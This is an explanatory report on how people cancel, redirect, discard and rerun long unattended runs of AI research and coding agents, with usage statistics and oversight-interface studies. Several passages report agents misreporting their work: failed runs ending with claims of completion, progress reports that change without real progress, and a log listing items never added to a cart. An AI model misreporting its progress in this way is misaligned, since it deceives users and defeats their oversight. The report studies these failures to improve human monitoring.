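# Stopping, discarding and rerunning long background runs of AI agents

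## Background runs and the ways they end

A background run is one piece of work, from launch to stop, that an AI agent does without the user being expected to watch. An AI agent here is a language model that chooses its own next steps and acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Two kinds of product work this way. Deep-research tools search many sources and write a report, and cloud coding agents edit a software project's files on a remote computer and return the changes for review. Either kind of run may take minutes or hours.

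The user can still stop a run, change the agent's instructions partway through, let the run finish and discard the result, ask for corrections, or start again with a new prompt. These are all forms of oversight, which here means anything a person does before, during or after a run to limit, check or correct the agent's work. It is hard to establish how often people do each of these, because most published figures come from interactive coding sessions or public code proposals rather than logs of background runs, and figures with similar names measure different things.

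### A research request, from prompt to report

Suppose a user selects deep research in ChatGPT and asks which heat pumps suit an old stone house. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the tool may ask clarifying questions, and it then proposes a research plan that she can edit before the search begins. She can also limit the search to websites she names. While it runs, she can follow its progress, interrupt it to narrow the focus, or leave. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) said users would be notified when the research finished, but they could not interrupt and refine a search until an update in February 2026, a year after launch.

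The user gets a structured report with citations, a list of the sources used and a history of the agent's activity. OpenAI describes how to download and share the report but describes no step for accepting or rejecting it, so the product may not record her decision, if she makes one.

Competing tools follow much the same order. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, Gemini users can edit the plan and must click a button to start the research. That click ends a planned pause, which is a point, fixed in advance or chosen by the agent, where the run waits for the user. Users can then leave the chat until a notification arrives. *Deep Research stuck or not returning results*, a help page for the Chinese chatbot Kimi, also tells users that they can leave while the task continues. Anthropic's *Claude can now connect to your world* introduced an extended form of Claude's research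 mode, which splits the request into smaller parts and investigates each before compiling the report.

### A coding task, from prompt to pull request

Suppose the user wants an agent to repair a failing login test. In Anthropic's quickstart for Claude Code's cloud sessions, she picks a repository (a project's files and their history) and a permission mode. In plan mode, the agent proposes an approach and waits for her approval before it edits anything. In another mode, it makes changes without stopping for approval, and in a third, a classifier reviews its actions in her place.

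After she submits the task, the service copies the repository to an isolated virtual machine, runs any setup script and applies the network restrictions. The agent then reads code, edits it and runs tests. When it reaches a stopping point, it pushes a branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the main code as it was. She also receives a notification, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code in the cloud*. She can compare the old and new code line by line, comment on particular lines, and turn the branch into a pull request, a proposed change that the project's owners can merge or close. The conversation stays open, so she can also send the agent back to work.

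GitHub, which hosts most of the public pull requests discussed later, sells a similar product. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that works in its own temporary environment, on a branch that the user can choose to turn into a pull request. In the older workflow described in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025), the agent opened a draft pull request before making its changes. When a product works in that order, stopping a run halfway can leave an incomplete draft behind.

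Codex, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), also ran each task in a separate environment. Users could review the result, request revisions, open a pull request or copy the changes to their own machines. At launch, they could watch a run but could not redirect it. According to the June 2026 version of Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle*, Vibe Code Web had no control for cancelling or interrupting a run. These differences limit any comparison between products, since a low cancellation rate means little if users have no way to cancel.

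### Sitting beside the agent

In an interactive session, the user makes a request, waits, reviews the change and makes another. Anthropic calls this synchronous work and says it gives fine-grained control but requires attention throughout. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* similarly distinguishes agents inside its code editor, which need the user's active participation, from the cloud agent, which returns a pull request.

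A background run and a run the user watches may use identical software. According to Anthropic's quickstart, Claude Code behaves the same everywhere, and a user can watch a cloud session from beginning to end. A run is therefore a background run because of the arrangement between user and agent, which the user can change midway.

The makers also suggest different tasks for each mode. Anthropic recommends cloud sessions for well-defined tasks and local sessions for exploratory work or tasks that need frequent correction. If users follow this advice, interactive sessions will have more interruptions partly because their tasks are vaguer. An interruption rate measured in interactive sessions does not apply to background runs, even with the same agent and users.

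### How long runs last

The makers publish the following run lengths. Some are typical values and others are hard limits. Several date from 2025, and the underlying models have changed since then.

| Product | Length | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research (OpenAI) | 5 to 30 minutes | Launch, February 2025 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Google) | Usually 5 to 10 minutes, longer for complex reports | Current help page |
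| Claude Research (Anthropic) | Mostly 5 to 15 minutes, up to 45 | 2025 |
| Kimi Deep Research (Kimi) | Usually 10 to 25 minutes | Help page, undated |
| Codex cloud (OpenAI) | Typically 1 to 30 minutes | Launch, May 2025 |
| Copilot cloud agent (GitHub) | At most 59 minutes per session | Current documentation |
| Vibe Code Web (Mistral) | At most 24 hours per session | June 2026 |

None of these figures is a measured distribution of run times. A limit of 59 minutes or 24 hours doesn't show how long a run usually takes, and OpenAI's current help page for deep research gives no duration. The typical values are short, though, so someone who starts a ten-minute report and steps away may return too late to cancel it.

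### The possible endings

The terms below keep the same meaning throughout.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Used | The user takes the finished result, or any part of it, into her own work or decisions |
| Cancelled | She stops the run before it finishes and does not continue it |
| Redirected | She gives new instructions to a run, which continues from its present state |
| Discarded | She decides not to use the result of a finished run |
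| Left undecided | She neither uses nor rejects a finished result, often without reading it |
| Corrected by follow-up | She asks the agent, in the same conversation, to repair a finished result |
| Rerun | She starts a fresh run at the same goal, with the old prompt or a rewritten one, without the earlier run's context |

Redirecting and rerunning are not strictly endings. A redirected run continues and still has to end some other way, and a rerun is what the user does next, usually after cancelling or discarding something. GitHub's guide to tracking sessions mixes these acts slightly, because it lists describing the task wrongly and deciding to start over as a reason both to stop a session and to steer one. In the terms used here, a user who stops the session and launches a new one has cancelled and rerun, while a user who types a new description into the live session has redirected it.

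Runs also end without the user doing anything. Mistral distinguishes sessions that completed, timed out or failed with an error. Timeouts and errors belong in their own category, even when the user responds to them. For example, when a Copilot session stays stuck until it times out, GitHub's troubleshooting guide suggests unassigning the issue from the agent and assigning it again, which is a rerun without a prior cancellation.

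### Turns, runs, sessions and pull requests

A turn is the work an agent does from a user message until it next stops. A run can have several turns. If the agent presents a plan, waits for approval and then does the work, the run has two turns, and a redirect adds another. Repair work after a follow-up correction counts as a new run because the earlier run had already finished.

Of these terms, "session" varies the most in meaning. GitHub explained in 2025 that a comment asking Copilot to change its pull request starts a new session, so a GitHub session is close to a single run, and one pull request can span several sessions. An Anthropic cloud session stays open after the pull request is created and can contain many runs. In Microsoft's *Understand sessions and chats*, a session may hold several chats, each with its own history. Here, "session" means one continuing conversation with shared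 context, except in references to a product's own usage.

Users can also make it unclear whether a run has ended. Anthropic's reference page for cloud sessions explains how to pull a session into a terminal on one's own computer. The terminal receives a copy, and work done there does not appear in the cloud session. If the user continues in the terminal, the cloud session's log would show only that the agent stopped and the user did not return.

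Makers of AI agents choose their own units when they report usage. OpenAI's *Governance*, a guide for companies that use Codex, lists daily threads, turns, session starts, user messages and completed cloud tasks. Completed tasks make a poor denominator for a cancellation rate because the term, read plainly, excludes cancelled tasks. The guide says OpenAI does not supply an acceptance rate for suggestions because it would be close to 100%, since users usually accept a change before judging it. Such a rate would therefore show little about how users judged the changes.

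### Hard cases

Closing the browser tab while an agent works does not cancel the run. Anthropic states that the session continues by design until the agent finishes its task and then sits idle, and GitHub says that sessions in its cloud sandboxes are not tied to the device that started them. Kimi's help page tells users that they can leave the page but should not click the button that stops generation. How the run ends depends on whether the user later returns to the result. Archiving and deleting are just as ambiguous. Archiving a Claude Code session only hides it from a list, and a user may delete a session because she has already merged its work.

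A run can also end when the agent pauses to ask a question and the user, having forgotten about it, never answers before the session expires. This is a timeout, even though her absence caused it, because she did not stop the run and there was no finished result for her to leave undecided in the sense defined above.

A user might skim a twenty-page report for one link. She has used the result, if only a small part of it, if she follows the link and relies on what she finds, but has left it undecided if she takes nothing and forgets about it. The two cases look the same to an outside observer, who sees only an opened report and a few seconds of scrolling. Any rate of use for research reports must therefore come from asking people or from guesswork.

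A run is harder to classify when the user stops it because the partial result already answers her question, since it is both cancelled and successful. The ending describes what happened to the run, so a study of satisfaction must separately record whether she kept anything. Even when there is no partial result, cancelling doesn't necessarily mean the user is unhappy with the agent. GitHub gives two reasons for stopping a session, which are that the user made a mistake in her own description or that the change turns out not to be needed. It lists an agent heading in the wrong direction as a reason to steer.

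In the last case, a maintainer closes a pull request because a second run produced a better one. The first run is discarded and the second is a rerun, even though the user got what she wanted. If she had asked for the improvement as a follow-up on the original pull request, the record would contain one merged pull request and no discard. Users also plan for discards when they launch several runs at once on the same task and keep only the best.

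### Ten runs, counted several ways

The following ten runs are invented. One user works in five sessions, lettered A to E, and opens a pull request for each task after the agent finishes it.

| Session | Run | Turns | What happens | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | User approves a plan, agent does the work | Corrected by follow-up |
| A | 2 | 1 | Agent repairs the result | Corrected by follow-up |
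| A | 3 | 1 | Agent repairs it again | Used |
| B | 4 | 3 | User approves a plan, redirects once | Used |
| B | 5 | 1 | New task, user spots an error in her prompt | Cancelled |
| C | 6 | 2 | Rerun of run 5 with a planning step | Used |
| D | 7 | 3 | User approves a plan, redirects once | Discarded |
| D | 8 | 2 | New task with a plan, user never opens the result | Left undecided |
| E | 9 | 3 | User approves a plan, redirects once, then finds the change unnecessary | Cancelled |
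| E | 10 | 2 | New task with a plan | Used |

She cancels twice that afternoon, which can correctly be reported as 10% of turns (2 of 20), 20% of runs (2 of 10) or 40% of sessions (2 of 5, because the cancellations fall in different sessions). Under GitHub's usage, the ten runs would make about ten sessions, and the rate per session would drop to 20%. It would also be correct to count every interruption, whether or not the run continued afterwards. That adds the three redirects and gives 25% of turns, 40% of runs and 60% of sessions.

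Counting pull requests gives yet another result. The set yields six, of which the owners merge four and close one, while one stays open. The merge rate is 80% if the open one is excluded, although the user used the results of only four runs in ten. This rate doesn't count the cancelled runs, which produced no pull request, or the two rounds of repair.

Published studies also choose which results to count. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in public projects and found that maintainers had merged 83.8% of them. They had first excluded 54 that were still open, which they assumed were still under development, though some may have been finished work that nobody had reviewed. They also describe Claude Code as a tool that developers instruct from the command line, so an unknown share of the pull requests came from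 interactive sessions. The 83.8% covers only pull requests that reached a decision, so it leaves out runs that users stopped before the agent had proposed anything.

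## How often people stop an agent while it works

The best public evidence on work that users stop early comes from counts of interruptions in interactive Claude Code sessions. A user interrupts by halting the agent partway through a turn, and may then redirect the run or cancel it. The published rates combine the two, so every interruption figure below includes an unknown share of cancellations.

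### Interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API, which customers use to build their own agents. The API data covered thousands of deployments, but Anthropic could not link separate requests into sessions. It could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, so the interruption figures come from Claude Code and describe interactive use in late 2025 and early 2026.

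The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, changed much more, rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has since declined somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

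Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Automatic approval of all actions also rose with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users who approve each step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

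That explanation is plausible, but the data don't rule out others. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that Claude Code asks for approval by default, which pushes newcomers towards supervising through approvals. People who dislike the tool presumably also leave before their 750th session, so the experienced group is partly self-selected. The 5% rate doesn't show that new users intervene less overall, because refusing a proposed step is also an intervention.

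### Why users interrupt

Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 interruptions together with the surrounding conversation and group them by apparent reason.

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step herself | 7% |
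| To change the requirements partway through | 5% |

These reasons add up to 68%, and Anthropic says the list is not exhaustive. Claude inferred them from transcripts, and nobody asked the users.

People who interrupt to add context or change the requirements (37% of interruptions) probably want the agent to carry on, so these count as redirects. People who have enough help or want to do the next step themselves (14%) have probably finished with the run. Interruptions because the agent was slow or hanging (17%) could be either, as could those with no listed reason (32%). If this reading is right, cancellations make up between 14% and 63% of interruptions. Even the lower figure includes many users who left satisfied. Data on what users did after interrupting would show the actual share, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

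### Interruption and pushback among open-source developers

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check. Its dataset contains sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that logs conversations with coding agents and links them to the code that developers eventually save. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts, from over 700 projects. The developers are early adopters who all opted in, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes Entire. The dataset excludes private company code.

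The dataset covers several agents, but the researchers calculated interruption rates only from Claude Code sessions so they could compare the rates with Anthropic's. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. The rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, and it was between 3.5% and 5.2% whether the agent wrote none, some or nearly all of the saved code. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, even shorter than in Anthropic's data, but the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

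Users objected after the agent had stopped about ten times as often as they interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues call these objections pushback and found them after 45.7% of turns. Pushback includes messages that correct the agent, reject its work or report that something is broken. Most of it would count in this report as follow-up correction, though a user who writes "undo that" has discarded the result. Together, interruption and pushback followed about half of all prompts.

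The pushback figure is less reliable than the interruption figure. Interruptions have a fixed marker in the logs, but a language model had to judge whether each of the other messages was pushback. The model agreed with the researchers' labels on 79 of 100 test messages. Its instructions also counted a change of requirements as a correction, so some of the 45.7% reflects users changing their minds. Still, the gap is tenfold and would remain even if many messages were misclassified. In these sessions, users mostly corrected the agent after it had handed the work back.

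Some interruptions also happen before the agent has changed anything. Claude Code's command for leaving planning mode was the final action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though it makes up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions. In these cases the user interrupted just as the agent had finished a plan, which is closer to turning down a proposal than to stopping work in progress. Other interruptions did stop work in progress. For example, one user asked for an update to a project's README file (its introductory notes), but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

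Baumann and colleagues also read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings. The two most common problems were work unrelated to the request and user interruptions that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything meaningful. This suggests that some interruptions are real cancellations after a bad start. However, the model that rated the sessions had instructions to treat an abrupt stop as a bad sign and to weigh the ending heavily, so such sessions were bound to be among the lowest rated. The 50 sessions are also less than 0.3% of the dataset, so they don't show how common this ending is.

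A larger problem is that the dataset leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent produced, because those logs never reach the public project. The researchers calculated how far the average success rating, 73.2 out of 100, would fall if the missing sessions had scored zero. It would fall to 65.9 if missing sessions made up 10% of the total, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. Nobody knows the real share. If users interrupted the missing sessions more often than the others, the 4.5% figure for interruptions is too low.

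People can also give up on an agent without interrupting it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, novices abandoned 19%, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. "Novice" here means inexperienced at the task, whereas the earlier study counted sessions with the tool, so the two groups only partly overlap. Still, a low interruption rate among beginners does not show that they are getting what they want.

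### From turns to sessions

When 4.5% of turns are interrupted, the share of sessions with an interruption can be much higher. SWE-chat has about 12.7 prompts per session (229,000 prompts divided by 18,000 sessions). If each turn independently had a 4.5% chance of interruption, about 56% of sessions of that length would have no interruptions (0.955 to the power of 12.7), and about 44% would have at least one.

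The result depends heavily on the number of turns. In its study of expertise, Anthropic found about four turns in a typical session, and using that number gives much lower figures.

| Interruption rate per turn | Turns per session | Sessions with at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (SWE-chat) | 12.7 | 44% |
| 4.5% (SWE-chat) | 4 | 17% |
| 5% (newer users, Anthropic) | 4 | 19% |
| 9% (experienced users, Anthropic) | 4 | 31% |

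The percentages in the last column are all calculated rather than measured. The 44% figure also combines an interruption rate from Claude Code with an average length from all the agents in the dataset.

Using an average length also overstates the share of sessions with an interruption when a few sessions are very long. Suppose four sessions in five have 4 turns and the fifth has 47 or 48. The average is still 12.7, but the expected share falls from 44% to 31%, because the long sessions contain most of the turns and a session with several interruptions counts only once.

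Interruptions are unlikely to be independent. A user who stops an agent for misunderstanding her may have to stop it again two minutes later, and some people interrupt far more readily than others. At 4.5% of 12.7 turns, sessions average about 0.57 interruptions. These would affect at most 57% of sessions, if no session had more than one, and only 14% if they always came in groups of four. The 44% estimate assumes independence, and replacing it with a more reliable figure would require counting the interrupted sessions directly.

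Anthropic has published one per-session figure, which covers its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. "Interventions" probably covers more than interruptions, so this drop may not conflict with the finding that experienced users interrupt more. Even if people interrupted 9% of turns, a session would need about 37 turns to reach 3.3 interruptions.

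### What happens in the longest turns

Most background runs last much longer than 45 seconds, so the rare long turns in interactive sessions are a better comparison. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams, used its proprietary data to sort Claude Code turns by length and estimate how much of each one involved the user. Jellyfish defines human involvement as low when the user is active for no more than 30% of the turn. Involvement was low in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile.

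The measure would produce much the same pattern even if users behaved identically in every turn, so this isn't strong evidence that people leave long turns alone. Suppose a user spends one minute typing a request and then does nothing. She has been active for half the time if the agent works for one minute, but for only about 1% of the time if it works for 94 minutes. She would have to be active for more than 28 minutes of a 94-minute turn to get out of the low band.

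Jellyfish also says that it can't tell from its data whether a user interrupted the agent or added context. The measure appears to track what people type, so a user who reads along without typing would count as uninvolved. Some of these turns also need little supervision. In one, the agent spent more than three hours waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. In another, it was only running a scheduled check every ten minutes.

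A similar trend appears in Anthropic's API data when tasks are compared by complexity rather than length. Humans were involved in 87% of the actions agents took on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper estimates, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Some decline is expected, since approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code sessions, however, users interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, although Claude's own questions increased faster. People seem to check fewer individual steps on difficult work but still intervene when they are present.

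### Cancellation rates for background runs

A search found no public cancellation rate for any deep-research product or cloud coding agent. The most likely source was *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, June 2026), OpenAI's study of how individual subscribers, outside organisations and its own staff use Codex. The main text reports how many people use Codex, what they ask for, how long their agents run and how many they run at once, but it gives no rate of interruption or cancellation. The study adds up the active time of each user's turns, so a run stopped after ten minutes would add about ten minutes to that user's total.

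Research on interrupting agents doesn't measure how often people interrupt them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), for example, tests how well web-browsing agents adapt when new instructions arrive partway through a task, but the experimenters decide when those instructions arrive.

The Codex study does show how much agent work must go unwatched. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran Codex turns for a combined 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work per day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock, which is more than anyone could watch. Such heavy use is exceptional, though. During the week before that date, 28.6% of OpenAI users had at least five agents working at once at some point, while 63.9% of individual subscribers and 67.4% of organisational users never had two turns overlapping in separate conversations.

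The interactive figures can't give a reliable cancellation rate for long background runs, because the estimate depends entirely on how one extrapolates. If newer users stop 5% of turns, they might also stop 5% of hour-long runs. But if they had a 5% chance of stopping in each 45-second period, they would stop 98% of runs before the hour was up, since an hour contains 80 such periods. The interactive data can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because so few turns are long. Out of 1,000 Claude Code turns, users interrupt roughly 50 to 90, and only about one lasts longer than 45 minutes. Whether users interrupted every turn of that length or none, the overall rate would change by only about 0.1 percentage points. An interruption rate for each band of turn length would be much more useful, but Anthropic breaks its rates down in other ways, as do Baumann and colleagues.

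The requests also differ in size. In a sample of individual Codex users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, the first turn of a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that a model estimated would take an experienced person over an hour. Later turns tended to be smaller refinements. An average over all turns therefore includes many small follow-ups, whereas a background run usually starts with a large request.

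The reasons for stopping would change too. Slowness matters much less to a user who has gone to lunch than to one waiting at the screen, and users can only take the next step themselves if they are there. But an agent that misunderstands the request at the start of an unwatched run can continue in the wrong direction for an hour, when a user watching it might have corrected it within a minute.

A user has to look at a run before it ends in order to stop it. In an interactive session she is usually already there, so the interruption rate mostly reflects how she judges the agent's work. In a background run, the cancellation rate also depends on how often she looks. If users check 20% of their runs and stop a quarter of those, they cancel 5% of all runs. If they check every run and stop one in twenty, they also cancel 5%. These two patterns can't be told apart from a record of launches and cancellations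 unless it also includes when users opened each run.

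## Progress logs, notifications and live views as prompts for cancelling

Products offer three kinds of display that might prompt a user to check a run she has left alone. A progress log lists the agent's steps, but she has to open it to see them. A notification alerts her at a time set by the product. A live view shows what the agent is doing as it happens, such as the web page it is reading, but she has to be watching.

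In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, an interface for running agents that operate a web browser. The interface keeps a text log with screenshots, shows the browser live, and notifies the user when an action needs approval.

ChatGPT and Gemini notify users when a report is ready, which is too late to prompt a cancellation. A notification can do that only if it arrives during the run, for instance because the agent is stuck or needs an answer.

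### From signal to cancellation

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for cues, interprets them and gathers evidence until it justifies stepping in. For a background run, the user has to notice a cue, understand it, judge that the run is off course and find a way to act. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, the user would cancel only about 41% of the runs that should be cancelled.

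Users often fail to notice that an agent is stuck or finished because nothing tells them when to look. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) makes this point about any control that depends on the user's initiative, and concludes that most errors go undetected while the agent works. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people how they used AI tools, and 12 described turning to other work during long tasks and checking back by hand. People often found an agent long after it had got stuck or finished. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company, one of whom missed the end of runs "all the time" even though they were watching for it.

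Logs and live views are harder to understand than notifications. Ten of the 12 people in those interviews often watched their agents, but most found the stream of steps illegible. One participant could not evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it." By contrast, developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents.

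A notification is easy to read but may be wrong. *CURA* (2026) examined an agent that operates a desktop computer and found that 64 of its 71 failed runs ended with a claim of completion and none with a declaration of failure. Asking the agent for a progress report may not help, because *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that such reports can change when actual progress does not.

A user can also understand a cue and still see no reason to intervene. One participant in the Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent was not on the official website and said this rather defeated the purpose, but trusted the result anyway. By contrast, one of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed stopped an agent after seeing it "looking at the wrong folder", which is easy to recognise if the user knows where her files are.

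Finally, she needs a control that works, which some of the products described earlier have lacked. Even a working stop button can be too limited. Participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to go back to the step with the error, change it and continue from there. Without that option, a user who spots one bad step late in a good run may reasonably let it finish.

### What the cues reveal

In a log or live view, the current source, stated plan and reasoning summary show where the agent is heading. Elapsed time, failed tests and spending show how much trouble it is having.

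| Cue | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Current source or file | The agent is looking in the wrong place | It may need that source for comparison |
| Stated plan | The agent has misread the request | It can carry out a good plan badly |
| Reasoning summary | The agent has made a doubtful assumption | The summary may omit the decisive choice |
| Elapsed time | The agent may be stuck | Difficult tasks also take a long time |
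| Failed test | Part of the work is broken | Agents often fail and then recover |
| Spending | The agent may be going round in circles | Useful work costs money too |

The plan is the earliest of these cues and one of the quickest to read. One participant in the *Sidekick* study checked the agent's to-do list before switching to other work.

Total elapsed time is a weak cue when users don't know how long a task should take. One person told Pu and colleagues that a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". A single step that runs unusually long may be more informative. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed sampled records of GitHub Copilot use from the first week of June 2026. At the 95th percentile, a failed terminal command took 48 times as long as a successful one. *CURA* compared alarms based on an agent's behaviour with simple alarms based on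 run length. With the same limit on false alarms, the behavioural alarms caught more failures while the agent was still working.

Failed tests and rising costs often appear together. In the Copilot data, about 9% of turns contained long cycles of failure and retry, with a median of 36 calls to the language model. Agents often worked through several failures before reaching a solution, so the first failed test is a poor reason to cancel, much weaker than the tenth failure of the same test.

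Chang and colleagues' prototype, Sidekick, is based on similar reasoning. A second model compares screenshots from before and after each action to see whether the action worked. The display turns from green to yellow after more than three consecutive errors, to orange after more than six, and to red after more than eight, when Sidekick also pauses the agent. This is good for catching agents that are stuck. But the second model may check each action against the agent's current subgoal, so the display could stay green while the agent competently pursues the wrong subgoal.

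### A log that shows the wrong election

Suppose a user asks a deep-research tool to compare what British parties promised on housing at the 2024 general election. Two minutes into the ten-minute run, the agent opens the 2019 Conservative manifesto, then the Labour and Liberal Democrat manifestos from the same year.

She could notice the mistake almost at once in a live view, if she is watching and the title stays on screen long enough to read. With a log, she could notice it whenever she opens the list of sources. If she looks after four minutes, she finds three documents with 2019 in their titles, and anyone can understand those titles.

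One manifesto from 2019 might be background, but three in a row with nothing from 2024 make that unlikely. If a reasoning summary described 2019 as the latest election, she would know the agent had the wrong year. She can then stop the run with six minutes left or, if the product allows it, give the agent the right year and let it continue.

If she relies on the notification, she learns nothing until the ten minutes are up. She may still spot the wrong year in the finished report, but by then it is too late to save time by cancelling the run. Whether a check at four minutes would have been worth her time depends on how often such mistakes happen.

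### A log with nothing wrong in it

A log can also lead to a wrong answer even when every entry is true. The following example adapts a task from the Magentic-UI study, with invented prices. A family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old wants to know how much annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save them over four visits.

The agent opens the official website and finds day tickets at $40 for each adult and $30 for the older child, with free entry for the younger one. Four visits would cost $440. The passes cost $300 for the whole family, so the agent reports a saving of $140.

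However, the family lives in Washington State, and residents who tick a box on the ticket page pay only $30 and $20. Their four visits would cost $320, which reduces the saving to $20. The agent never ticked the box, so the log has no entry about it.

Someone reading this log would see an official source, correct prices and correct arithmetic. She would have no reason to cancel, even if the log described the same steps more clearly. She would have a reason only if she already knew about the discount or saw a list of the agent's assumptions.

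In the study, Magentic-UI assumed that the family lived outside the state. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the system prompted the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three users noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the task produced a wrong answer.

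Logs can also contain false entries. In another task, ordering a pizza, the log listed three items as added to the shopping cart. The participant believed it, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

### What people catch when they check a finished run

These results come from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once. In the other two, participants looked at finished runs and judged whether the answers were correct.

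The second study compared three summaries of a run, with the full log always available. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation summary explained the answer in text and linked it to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They took longest with the specification, averaging about 525 seconds per task, compared with 390 for each of the other two.

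Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. That would explain the poor result of the flowchart, which shows little besides the process. However, each summary had its own set of three tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks.

The third study was a controlled comparison with 12 new participants. The researchers added a specification to the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged eight finished runs, four in this new display and four in a version of the original display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per run and could use a web browser freely.

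| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per run | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when identifying a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't give the counts in the second row, but its percentages and averages imply them. Accuracy rose slightly because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one. They didn't catch more errors, missing 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the new display made them more confident about the ones they missed.

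With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved in identifying wrong answers includes zero. The interval for the increase in false confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations.

The green ticks in the new display may explain the extra confidence, as the researchers suggest. The display put a tick beside each completed requirement, and the researchers prepared these ticks by hand from the agent's own record. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the display still showed a tick, so users saw the agent's mistake a second time in a form that looked like an independent check.

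The runs in the second and third studies had already finished, so participants could not cancel them. The studies test only whether people can understand and judge a run. The conditions were also favourable, because participants knew they were there to check and had no other work to do.

### AgentGUI and Calm Agent

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) got better results in *AgentGUI* by asking an easier question. Their interface shows agents as workers in a pixel-art office, each with a timeline, an activity feed and a view of the commands it has run. The user can interrupt an agent's turn with new instructions.

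In a test of the displays, eight participants each studied two recorded runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard for the same agent. They answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as what the agent had done, how the time was spent and which files it had produced. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant, although one low score with the dashboard contributed to the gap in accuracy. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

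Participants knew from the questions what to look for, and the quiz included guidance on where to find it. AgentGUI therefore helped people understand a run once they had a specific question, which is only one of the four steps. Deciding whether a run should continue was not part of the study, and the paper leaves live human steering to future work.

One study tested an automated manager, a model that reviews the work when an agent stops before completing its task and sends it back with comments. In 50 runs at each of four agent sizes, one review raised the completion rate at every size, from 44% to 78% in the best case. This is promising, but the manager checked the work after the agent had stopped, and no person was involved.

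*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interfaces should make short visits easy, because a task may run for hours while the user gives it a few seconds at a time. A user might visit to delegate (set or revise the goal), adjust (use an existing control, such as pause) or check (read the status without giving an instruction). The agent can also ask for attention when it needs information.

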